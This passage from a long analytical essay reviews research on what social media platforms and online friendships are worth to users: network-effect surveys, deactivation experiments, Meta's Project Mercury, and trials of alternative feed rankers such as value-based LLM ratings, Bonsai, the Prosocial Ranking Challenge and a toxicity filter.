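| $60 | $50 | She stays | $0 |
| $40 | $50 | She leaves and gets $50 | −$10 |

A participant's best strategy is to state truthfully the least she would accept to leave the platform, because her figure affects whether she leaves but not how much she receives for leaving. If she overstates it, she can miss a deal she would have liked, and if she understates it, she can be committed to one she regrets.

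For *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2026), Aral, Benzell and colleagues surveyed 19,923 US users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X in two waves. The dollar values come from the second wave, of 9,395 people in late 2023. Each person saw a list of sums rising in steps of $5 and, for each sum, chose between taking the money and keeping the platform for a month. The researchers made real offers to between one in 100 and one in 200 participants, and 70% of those offered cash to leave did so.

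| Platform | Average value of a month's access | Share from direct connections | That share in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $101 | 23.7% | $24 |
| Instagram | $91 | 13.4% | $12 |
| LinkedIn | $87 | 8.9% | $8 |
| X | $78 | 8.1% | $6 |

(The paper states only the highest and lowest shares. The other two follow from its estimates.)

Time spent is a weak guide to these values. People who used a platform for more than an hour a day valued it at only $9 to $15 a month more than people who used it less. Those who spent 10–30 minutes a day valued it more, on average, than those who spent 31–60 minutes. A company that measured users' benefit by time spent would greatly overstate the difference in benefit between light and heavy users.

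The paper also multiplies the averages by the number of US users and concludes that each platform gives Americans between $53 billion and $215 billion of value a year. The table behind this calculation swaps the monthly values for LinkedIn and X. Correcting this lowers X's total from about $53 billion to $47 billion and raises LinkedIn's from $105 billion to $116 billion.

### How much of the value comes from connections

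The share from direct connections is the closest thing in this research to a price for having one's friends on a platform. Aral and colleagues did not remove anyone's friends to find it. They compared people with many connections and people with few, using a model in which connections matter because they pass on news:

$$V = \delta + \lambda\,(1 - e^{-zC})$$

*V* is what the platform is worth to a user, *C* is her number of connections, and δ is what the platform would be worth to her with no connections. λ is the value of getting a piece of news, and *z* reflects how likely any one connection is to deliver it. Each extra friend adds less value than the one before because more of the news they share is news she has already heard. For example, once one friend has told Ana that Ben is moving home, hearing it from a second friend tells her nothing new.

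For Facebook, the estimates are about $77 for δ, $30.50 for λ and 0.015 for *z*. Fifty friends would add about $16 a month to what Facebook is worth to Ana, 150 would add $27, and 300 would add $30.

The model suits job openings better than friendship. Carla can pass on Ben's news, but she can't replace him as a friend, and a formula based on repeated messages treats the two as interchangeable. The $77 figure is also hard to take literally. It implies that the average user would want $77 to give up Facebook even if she knew nobody on it, and few people in the survey have probably been in that situation.

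Aral and colleagues acknowledge that the number of connections people had did not vary randomly. Sociable people may have more Facebook friends and also enjoy the site more, which would inflate the estimate. The researchers suggest that popular people may also have better uses for their time, which would lower it. They also think the shares may be too low because they leave out some of the value of talking to friends directly. Using Facebook Messenger was associated with valuing Facebook at about $12 more a month.

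The order of the platforms is less certain than the table suggests. The main estimates put Instagram's share 10 percentage points below Facebook's, but another set of comparisons in the paper's supplement puts it almost 8 points above.

Individual ties are harder to price. In a laboratory study, Aral and colleagues asked 316 students how much they would need to be paid to disconnect on Instagram from one, five or ten randomly chosen contacts for a semester. The students wanted almost $30 on average to lose one. At that rate, a few hundred contacts would be worth thousands of dollars, far more than people ask to give up the whole platform. Dividing Facebook's $24 by the average user's 605 friends gives about 4 cents a month per friend.

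The researchers suspected that the students' prices included more than the value of the contact. Suppose a contact is worth one cent to Ana, but she would want $10 to let researchers check her account. She would ask for $10.01, about a thousand times what the contact is worth. If the whole platform were worth $20 to her, the same $10 would raise her price by only half, to $30. Students may also have asked for more because people dislike losing things they already have, and because cutting someone off may offend that person.

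Aral and colleagues treat the fear of giving offence as a distortion, which is reasonable if the aim is to price a source of information. But if Ana would refuse money to block Ben because it might hurt him, her refusal is evidence about their friendship, and a price that excludes this concern omits part of the relational value.

### Ranking eight contacts

Because of these problems, the researchers asked people to rank their contacts instead of pricing them. In the first wave, from February 2021 to May 2022, 10,528 people each named their four closest connections and any four others. They described how they knew each person and how often they met, then ranked the contacts from most to least valued on the platform. The researchers converted each rank into a score:

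$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{\text{number ranked}}\right)$$

With eight contacts, the first scores 100, the second 87.5 and the last 12.5, so one place is worth 12.5 points.

Across the four platforms, contacts whom participants met several times a week ranked about half a place higher (6.1 points) than those they never met, and contacts they lived with ranked about one and a third places higher (16.1 points). When the researchers analysed all the characteristics together, frequent meetings predicted a contact's rank better than family ties or shared age or race.

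According to the paper's abstract, stronger ties are more valuable on Facebook and Instagram, and weaker ties are more valuable on LinkedIn and X. But according to the main text, people value closer ties more on all four platforms, and the supplement's tables support this.

| Difference in score | Facebook | Instagram | LinkedIn | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People they live with, compared with people they never meet | 22.3 | 13.2 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
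| Family and family friends, compared with people known online or through a shared interest | 7.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

The closer tie scored higher in every comparison. The abstract is right only in that closeness matters less on LinkedIn and X than on Facebook, and even then the platforms don't fall into the groups it suggests. Instagram looks more like LinkedIn and X in the first row, and LinkedIn looks like Facebook in the second. Even on LinkedIn, family members and family friends scored 3.0 points higher than people known through work.

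That last result is odd if people were ranking contacts by professional usefulness, since fairly weak ties did most to help members change jobs in LinkedIn's experiments. Perhaps people can't tell in advance which acquaintance will hear of an opening. Or perhaps they were ranking contacts by how much they cared about them, regardless of the question.

Other evidence supports the second explanation. Participants ranked the people they lived with highest, although being connected to them on Facebook should add little. If Ana lives with Carla, for example, she hears Carla's news over breakfast. Participants also gave higher ranks to contacts they were connected to on another platform, although a second way of reaching someone should make the first less necessary. Aral and colleagues take this as a sign that connections on different platforms complement each other. They acknowledge that people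 choose whom to connect with on several platforms, and that they did not define "most valued" in the survey.

Ana has not seen Ben for six years, so she would probably rank him low, but Facebook may be the only place where she would hear from him. If the feed dropped both Ben and Carla, she would lose touch only with Ben. A platform that ordered its feed by such rankings would favour the friends who least need it to stay in touch.

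The financial incentives behind the rankings were also weaker than the paper implies. The prize for selected participants depended partly on giving accurate details about their contacts, but not on ranking them honestly. None of the people selected for payment in the first wave replied. The researchers point out that participants still believed they might be paid when they answered, and that the results were similar in an analysis of only each person's four closest contacts.

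### How people feel after leaving

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists measured both how much money people wanted before leaving Facebook and how they felt afterwards, in an experiment published in 2020 as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They paid users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. At the outset, participants wanted an average of $180 to do this, and the median was $100.

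People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with family and friends. They knew less about the news and held less polarized views. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment they used Facebook less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again, which suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they would miss it.

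*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which academics ran with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. It covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Both groups therefore knew the study was about leaving social media, which should have reduced the difference in how they expected to feel.

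Afterwards, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into an index.

| Platform | Improvement (standard deviations) | *p* | *q*, adjusted for 61 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Instagram | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.139 |

The last column matters because the experiment measured 61 main outcomes, most of them political. If leaving had no effect on any of them, we would still expect about three to have *p*-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted figure, *q*, estimates the share of findings that would be false if we accepted every result at least as strong as this one. Facebook's result easily passes the 0.05 threshold the researchers set in advance, but Instagram's doesn't. A reader who cared only about mood from the start could reasonably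 use the unadjusted figure for Instagram, but that result is still weaker evidence than Facebook's.

The subgroup results need more caution, because the researchers chose these groups after registering their plan. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. On Facebook, people over 35 improved most.

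These effects look small in absolute terms. The improvement from leaving Facebook, 0.060 standard deviations, would move the median person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. On the survey's original answer scale, the average change across both platforms was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The effects look larger when compared with psychological treatment, which improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in a review of 419 trials. Leaving Facebook did about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram about 15%. Seven earlier experiments on leaving platforms, most of them small, found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations.

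The experiment may understate the effect of leaving. The comparison group also left for a week, so the experiment measures only the effect of five more weeks away. Any relief that came in the first week and lasted would appear in both groups and cancel out. Participants also moved much of their time to similar apps. Those who left Facebook used its app 37 minutes a day less, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram used it 20 minutes a day less and spent all of that time on other apps. For them, the experiment mostly compared Instagram with apps like TikTok and YouTube rather than with time spent with friends.

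Other features of the study could make the estimate too high for the average user. The study accepted only people who would leave for $25 a week. Judging by the prices people asked in 2018, about half of Facebook's regular users would have refused that offer. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and those most attached to their Facebook friends probably stayed out. Participants also reported their moods knowing what they had been paid to do, so expectations may still have influenced their answers.

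Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test non-experimental methods. They estimated the effect of social media by comparing heavy users with light users and by following the same people over time. Both approaches gave estimates that differed from the experimental result by unpredictable amounts and were sometimes in the wrong direction. This is a good reason to trust the panel studies of loneliness and Facebook use less than the experiments, at least on questions of cause.

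But we can learn little about friendship from the experiment. Researchers asked participants about happiness, depression and anxiety, but not about loneliness or whether they had lost touch with a friend. Participants could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp. If Ana had taken part, Ben could still have messaged her, but she would have missed a post announcing his move.

### Project Mercury

Meta had already run a study in which it asked participants about loneliness. The study's existence became public through lawsuits that accuse social media companies of harming young people. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reports that cases in federal and state courts in California have revealed documents that embarrass the companies.

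In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing that describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then ended the work and attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company, although staff privately told its head of policy that the findings were valid. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had quoted its documents selectively.

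Meta's concern about the media is fair. If Ana has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable, she may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. But this objection applies to nearly every study of this kind, and it is a better reason to improve the design than to stop. The election experiment, which Meta helped run later the same year, improved the design by having the comparison group leave for a week too.

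The fall in loneliness would be the most interesting result here if it held up, because leaving a site for keeping in touch with friends should make people lonelier. But the filing comes from one side in a lawsuit, and we don't have the size of the fall or the number of participants. A week is also too short for most people to lose touch with anyone. Ana might feel less lonely after a week without seeing photographs of other people's parties, but lonelier after a year in which nobody invited her to one.

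### Why people ask for money and still feel better

A person can want $100 to leave Facebook and still feel better without it, because the price and the mood survey measure different senses of welfare. Ana might want the money because she would miss Ben's news, her running club's announcements and the chance to sell a sofa, though these may not make her happier on an average day. People also pay for other things that do little for their mood, such as smoke alarms.

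She might also be wrong about what she wants. If she underestimates how long her impulsive self, as Kleinberg and colleagues call it, will keep her scrolling, she will ask for too much money to leave. In 2018, people asked for less after four weeks away, which fits this explanation. But they may also have found substitutes, or their friends may have got used to reaching them elsewhere.

A third reason is that the price depends on what everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students stayed. They then asked how much students would need to be paid, or would pay, for everyone at their university, including them, to leave.

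On average, students wanted $59 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram on their own. But they would have paid $28 for everyone to leave TikTok and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. If we set the value of a month when nobody uses the platform at zero, these averages imply the following.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$28 | −$10 |
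| Everyone uses it except the student | −$87 | −$57 |

A student on Instagram is $10 worse off than if the platform disappeared for everyone, but leaving by herself would make her another $47 worse off. A standard survey would count that $47 as a benefit of Instagram. Most of it could instead reflect the harm of being left out, which exists only because other people are still on the platform.

The values that Aral and colleagues found may partly reflect the same disadvantage of being off a platform that others still use, since each person imagined leaving alone. Their total of $215 billion a year for Facebook would then overstate what the country would lose if Facebook closed. But we can't correct the total by subtracting the students' figures, because missing a plan matters more on a university campus than in most places, and many Facebook users are much older.

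It is also unclear how seriously students took the offer of a collective exit. Aral and colleagues note that Bursztyn's team promised to carry out the deals only under conditions that the researchers knew could not occur. The students didn't know this, so they still had a reason to answer honestly, but none of them experienced a month in which the whole campus had left. They may have imagined long evenings together and forgotten that they use the platform to find out where to meet.

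The trap explains why people stay on a platform they wish did not exist, but not why people who leave alone feel better. The students valued leaving alone the least of the three situations, yet participants in the deactivation experiments did that and their moods improved slightly. Either being left out hurts less than people expect, or the harm is in something other than mood, such as missed plans and friendships that need more effort. Researchers could test these explanations by counting invitations and asking friends how close they felt.

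Nor do the prices or the mood scores include what Ana's absence costs Ben, who might have had a reply from her.

### What quitting takes away

The main problem with using these experiments to judge ranking is that people who quit lose their friends' posts, strangers' videos, political news and the ranking itself all at once. The 0.060 improvement is the net result, and very different combinations of effects could produce it. In the invented example below, a positive number means that losing that part of Facebook improves someone's mood.

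| What the person loses | Ana | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' posts | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Strangers' posts | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| News and politics | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| An order that keeps them scrolling | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **0.06** | **0.06** |

Both women feel 0.06 better after quitting. Carla would feel the same whether or not a new feed kept her friends' posts. Ana would gain 0.16 from a feed that kept her friends' posts and dropped the rest, nearly three times what she gains from quitting. A small effect from quitting may therefore combine a larger benefit and a larger harm from the platform that mostly cancel out, so a better ranking could help more than quitting does.

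Allcott and colleagues could examine one of these parts, election news, indirectly. If it were making people unhappy, those most involved in politics should have gained the most from leaving. The differences between them and less political users were too small to distinguish from chance, so the results don't support the idea that politics explained the improvement. Only about 6% of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 was political. The experiment had no similar way to separate the effects of friends' posts from those of strangers' posts.

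To measure the effect of one part of a feed, researchers have to change that part and leave the others alone. Meta withheld Reels from some Instagram users, though it judged the result by how much they used the app. Another experiment filtered out toxic posts and kept the rest of the feed.

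## Experiments with feeds ranked or filtered for other goals

A platform could keep its feed but stop selecting posts mainly for predicted engagement. Companies and researchers have tried several alternatives, such as ranking posts by survey answers and filtering for hostile language. Most of the tests measured whether the new feed did what its designers intended, and few measured anything about friends.

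### Survey answers as training labels

In 2019, Facebook surveyed users about who their closest friends were and which posts were worth their time. It can't ask every user about every friend and post, so it uses the answers as training labels for a model. The model learns which recorded facts go with a given answer, such as two people being tagged in the same photos or checking in at the same places, and predicts how everyone else would have answered.

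The prediction then enters the ranking score like any other. In the first example of Ana's feed, Ben's post scored 0.85 and the axe video 1.725. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that Ana would call Ben's post worth her time and a 50% chance for the video. Ben's post wins if the weight on this prediction is above

$$\frac{1.725 - 0.85}{0.9 - 0.5} \approx 2.2$$

But the model has to estimate the 90% from Facebook's data about Ana and Ben, which includes very little from the past six years. If it estimates 60% instead, the weight has to be above 8.75. Even after a survey corrects the goal of a ranking, the ranking can still depend on the same sparse data about behaviour.

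The closest-friends question is unusual because its answers describe a relationship rather than a post. The question should help most with friends like the two in Gilbert and Karahalios's study who kept in touch by phone, since a user can name a friend she never writes to on Facebook. It would do little for Ben, because Ana wouldn't list him today.

Milli and colleagues (2025) tested a more direct use of stated preferences in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They asked users of X about individual posts and found that the political posts the algorithm recommended left people feeling angry or sad. They then examined what would happen if the feed ranked posts by whether users said they wanted to see them. This ranking showed fewer angry and partisan posts and less hostility towards the other side, but it might also strengthen echo chambers,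 in which people hear mainly from those who agree with them.

Ranking posts by readers' stated preferences addresses impulsive clicking, but it still counts only value to the reader, not what a reply would be worth to the person who posted.

### Values chosen by the user

Users could say what kind of content they want instead of rating posts one by one. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a list of 19 basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value, and a post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings. The model's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual rater's were.

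Suppose Ana wants more caring and a little less pleasure, so she sets the weight for caring to 1, the weight for pleasure to −0.25, and the rest to zero. The ratings here are invented.

| Post | Caring | Pleasure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's tribute to her late grandmother | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben's news that he is moving home | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The axe video | 0 | 4 | −1 |

Ben's post now ranks above the axe post but far below the tribute. The system rates whether a post expresses care, not whether Ana cares about its author. People rarely use the language of values when they write to friends, and "I've found a flat near the station" expresses hardly any values.

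The experiments tested whether people could recognize feeds built this way. In the first, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly, and identified that version 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Caring was among the easier values to recognize, at 90%. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. Changing more weights made the feed harder to recognize. People who changed one weight recognized their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more did so 62% of the time.

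Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the order of 188 such feeds with X's own order, using a measure called Kendall's τ. It takes every possible pair of posts and counts how many pairs the two feeds put in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Identical feeds score 1 and reversed feeds score −1. The average was 0.06, so the two feeds ordered about 53% of pairs the same way, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance.

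Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. That conclusion is probably too strong. The τ near zero shows that the two orders differ, but not that the new one is better, since a shuffled feed would also have a τ near zero. The posts also all came from X's recommended feed, which had already filtered out those the user was predicted to ignore. The two rankings could easily disagree about the remaining posts even if they would have agreed about the discarded ones.

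Posts about pleasure and novelty dominated X's order, while the users' own settings brought up more posts about other people's welfare. But participants used the feeds only during a test session, and no one measured whether they felt better or heard more from their friends.

### Feeds described in the user's own words

Sliders limit Ana to values someone else has listed. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes Bonsai, a system for the social network Bluesky that lets her type what she wants. A language model turns her description into suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or avoid. She can edit both. The system collects recent posts from those sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 against her list and drops those that score zero. The system then orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity,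 weighted as she chooses.

Bonsai can help with a dormant tie. If Ana adds Ben's account as a source, the system will fetch his posts every half hour, even if she hasn't liked one in six years, but she has to think of him first. A request for "news from old friends" wouldn't help much, because the model can read the posts but has no record of who her old friends are. A setting that favoured popular posts could also work against Ben. It would bring engagement back into the ranking, because Bonsai measures popularity as likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies.

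Fifteen Bluesky users tried the system for a median of 11 days. They found new content, filtered out posts they considered irrelevant or toxic, and felt more in control, though building a feed took more effort than they were used to. In a separate check, annotators judged 70% of a sample of posts relevant to the feed instructions and thought 7% should have been excluded.

All but one of the participants were academics, and the study had no comparison group. It shows that such feeds can work for motivated people, and El Malki and colleagues claim no more than that. Some participants suggested combining written instructions with engagement-based ranking, which would save them some work.

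### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Most of the proposals so far were tested only briefly or on few people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. The server returned the posts in a new order, sometimes with some added or removed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. Three of the rankers had won a competition judged by academics.

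Two rankers moved "bridging" posts up the feed, meaning posts that a classifier scored highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of the two also moved toxic posts down. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts in which people took positions unusual for their party. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Add News inserted stories from reliable outlets.

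The first three columns of results are in standard deviations, and the last two are in minutes a day. Asterisks mark survey results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | User experience | Well-being | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise bridging posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Raise bridging, lower toxic posts | −0.042* | −0.016 | 0.003 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
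| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | 0.013 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being didn't change, and the sample was large enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. This makes the experiment one of the better tests of whether a ranking change affects general well-being, and the result fits Cunningham and colleagues' view that such effects are usually very small.

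Stray and colleagues asked people whether they had experienced a meaningful connection with others on each platform in the past two weeks. They had listed meaningful connections in advance as a separate outcome, but they combined the answers with those to three other questions, about learning something useful, being affected negatively and seeing content that was bad for the world, explaining that all four belong to an existing survey index. The combined score fell by 0.038. That could reflect fewer meaningful connections, or the same number and more unpleasant news, so the separate result on connections would be the most useful number in the experiment for a study of friendship.

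Stray and colleagues suggest that two of the rankers made the experience worse partly by replacing posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the table well. Diverse Approval also replaced posts with outside ones, and its effect on experience was close to zero. Add News removed no posts, though it could have pushed friends' posts further down.

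Participants also reported how comfortable they were having friends from their own party and from the other party. The gap between the two narrowed slightly, but the change could be due to chance. Because the question was about friendship in general, even a clear change would not have shown any effect on people's actual friendships.

The effect on use is less encouraging for platforms than the paper's subtitle, "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", suggests. The paper reports that the five rankers together cut use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and raised it by 0.32 on X. Those figures nearly match its results for the two bridging rankers alone, probably because the other three started a month later than the date the analysis assigned to most of the control group, which left the method with nobody to compare them with. A simple average of the results for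 all five rankers is a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and a rise of only 0.13 on X.

The changes in minutes look small because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X. In percentage terms, four of the rankers lowered Facebook use by roughly 5–8%, and Diverse Approval lowered X use by 17%. But the increases on X suggest that people would have stayed longer with a less hostile feed than they did with X's own ranking.

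### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that removing hostile posts made people more anxious and depressed. They had expected that it might help or harm. Yet it seems the safest of these changes, since hardly anyone says they want to be insulted.

Their browser extension scored every post and comment on Facebook, X and Reddit with Perspective, a Google classifier that predicts what share of human readers would call a text rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion. The extension hid any item that scored above 0.33 and closed the gap, except on Facebook, where it replaced hidden comments with the words "Deleted comment". For half of the treated group, it also hid posts that portrayed an opposing group as inferior or less than human.

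Hiding posts could upset people whatever the posts contain, so the researchers used two control groups. One kept the normal feed, and the other had posts hidden at random, at about the same rate as the filter. The experiment ran during the 2024 US election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. Of 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the survey six weeks later. The filter removed nearly all toxic items, which made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw.

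| Outcome | Effect of the filter (standard deviations) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression symptoms combined | +0.15 | 0.003 |
| Loneliness | +0.34 | 0.003 |
| Seeing oneself as having more good qualities than others | −0.19 | 0.037 |
| Fear of missing out | +0.07 | 0.64 |
| Anger | −0.03 | 0.82 |

On the clinical questionnaires, anxiety rose by 0.7 points out of 21 and depression by about 1 point out of 27. The share of people above the usual cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. The combined worsening is about two and a half times as large as the improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. However, the two experiments used different questionnaires, and the margin of error for the combined effect runs from about 0.05 to 0.25.

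Random hiding did no detectable harm. Compared with the random-hiding group alone, the filtered group was 0.20 standard deviations worse off, so the harm came from what the filter removed, not from removal itself. Treated people were no more likely than others to say that their social media experience had changed, so they were probably not reacting to a treatment they had noticed. Symptoms were still 0.13 higher after twelve weeks, though fewer people answered that survey. Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes the classifier, helped fund the trial, so bias in favor of a funder can't explain the finding that filtering did harm.

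### News inside a hostile post

Suppose Ben, a year after moving home, posts, "The idiots who run this place have just sacked half of us, me included." The classifier would probably flag the post and the extension would hide it. This would spare Ana an insult that wasn't aimed at her, but she wouldn't know that Ben had lost his job.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues explain their result roughly as follows. Hostile posts show users what people in their circle are doing, what they are fighting about and which side they are on. Filtering out these posts also removes that information, along with a sense that others are present. The rise in loneliness fits this explanation. It also fits that fear of missing out did not rise, because people who don't know a post is hidden have no reason to worry about missing it.

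The filter also did more harm to people who saw more posts from peers, meaning personal accounts rather than pages, public figures and other broadcasters. Among the 431 people in this analysis, the average harm was 0.18, and it was 0.11 larger for each standard deviation of extra peer content. That implies roughly 0.29 for someone one standard deviation above the average share of peer content and 0.07 for someone one below. People who mainly used Facebook or X were worse off with the filter, while the effect was close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organized by topic.

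Separately, the harm varied with people's politics. It appeared among Democrats and Republicans but hardly at all among independents, and it was greatest for people who saw the other party as evil or a threat. Most of the toxic political posts that clearly favoured one side favoured the user's side, so some of what people lost may have been the company of political allies, who weren't necessarily their friends.

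A rival explanation is moral comparison. When strangers behave badly online, readers can feel decent by contrast, and a feed without that behaviour removes the contrast. Treated people did rate themselves less favourably relative to others (*p* = 0.037), but this is weak evidence because the study had nine secondary outcomes and the result did not survive correction for multiple tests, whereas the loneliness result did. A separate measure of how virtuous people considered themselves didn't fall. Moral comparison also doesn't obviously explain why the harm would depend on peers, unless people compare themselves mainly with those they know.

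The 0.34 figure for loneliness, however, comes only from about 171 people in the second round, because the researchers added the question too late for the first round's six-week survey. First-round participants answered it only at twelve weeks, when the difference was 0.07 and could have been due to chance. Pooling the two results gives 0.21, which is probably the better estimate.

The peer result also has limitations. The study identified peers by signs such as how many participants saw an account and whether it was verified, so a "peer" could be a stranger with a small following. It counted peers among all the posts in a feed, not among those the filter hid. It also didn't assign people to have more or fewer peers in their feeds, so people whose feeds are full of personal accounts may differ in other ways that make them react badly to a filter.

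Random hiding is also hard to reconcile with the social explanation. It removed about 6% of what people would have seen, compared with about 8% for the filter, and some of what it hid must have been ordinary news from friends. If losing touch with one's circle causes the harm, random hiding should have caused some too. The social explanation could still be right if hostile posts carry more social news than the average post, as Ben's does, or if people had other ways to hear ordinary news. The trial didn't test either possibility.

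The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is another reason for caution. About 1,400 people used a ranker that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones on the same three platforms, and their well-being changed by no more than about 0.06 in either direction. Three researchers worked on both experiments, so carelessness by one team is unlikely to explain the difference. But the ranker moved hostile posts down the feed, where readers could still scroll to them, and the survey asked about cheerfulness and energy, not symptoms. The filter's true effect could also be near the bottom of its estimated range.

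Both samples were Americans who used social media on desktop computers and agreed to install tracking software, so the results may not hold on phones, where most people read their feeds. In the filter study, 31% of participants already had at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. The results also cover only effects on readers. A filter on everyone's feed would protect people from abuse directed at them, a benefit the trial wasn't designed to measure, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the conclusion that platforms should stop moderating. They suggest putting a warning on toxic posts instead of hiding them, or applying a less strict rule to peers than to public figures.

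Even if the effect turns out to be smaller than 0.15, the design shows how a well-meant substitute for engagement can go wrong. The filter scored posts by tone regardless of who wrote them, so it treated Ben's bad news the same as a stranger's abuse. Facebook's 2018 metric rewarded comments regardless of tone, and neither it nor the filter measured what a post meant to the two people involved.

### Measures of relationships and costs to platforms

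| Proposal | Information about relationships | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's survey labels | Whom users name as their closest friends | Not reported |
| Stated preferences on X | None | Not tested |
| Chosen values | None; "caring" describes the post | Not tested |
| Bonsai | None, unless the user names a friend's account | No comparison group |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Meaningful connection, as part of an index; comfort with friends from the other party | Mostly down on Facebook and up on X |
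| Toxicity filter | Readers' loneliness | Not tested; an earlier study by some of the same researchers found a fall |

Only Facebook's closest-friends question supplies information about particular relationships that a ranker could use. The loneliness and connection questions measured results afterward. In these studies, no one asked participants' friends whether they had heard from the participant more often or felt any closer.

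None of the experiments measured revenue. If advertising income moved in line with time spent, a ranker that cut Facebook use by 7% would also cut its advertising income by about 7%. That is a large sum for a change that moved polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The loss could be greater if a platform stopped ranking by engagement altogether. El Malki and colleagues cite the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, in which time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. They also cite a 38% drop in posts seen per day among Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years.

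Ranking with language models also takes money and time. The value-based feeds need 19 ratings for every post, and Bonsai scores each post again for each user's instructions. El Malki and colleagues name expense and delay among the reasons large platforms have been slow to adopt such systems. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, each ranker had half a second to return a new order, so the slower classification had to happen in advance. Ranking by the closest-friends answers would avoid most of this expense, because Facebook already trains models on surveys and would only need to give those models' predictions more weight.

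## Whether the value of a relationship can be measured for ranking

Facebook could cheaply give more weight to what users say about their closest friends, but those are often the friends who least need a feed to stay in touch. What a ranker needs to know is how much showing a post would change the relationship:

$$\Delta R = E[R \mid \text{post shown}] - E[R \mid \text{post not shown}]$$

*R* is the state of the relationship some months later. If Ana lives with Carla, *R* is high for that friendship and Δ*R* is close to zero. For Ben, *R* is low, but Δ*R* could be large.

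A usable measure of *R* would have to cover both people, since a friendship can be good for one and a burden to the other. It would have to span months or years, because friendships fade that slowly, and include contact off the platform, such as the phone call that Ben's post might prompt. It would also have to resist gaming by users, publishers and the company itself.

| Candidate | Both people | Months or years | Contact elsewhere | Hard to game |
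|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness rating | If both answer | If repeated | Yes | Only if little depends on it |
| Loneliness scale | No | If repeated | Yes | Only if little depends on it |
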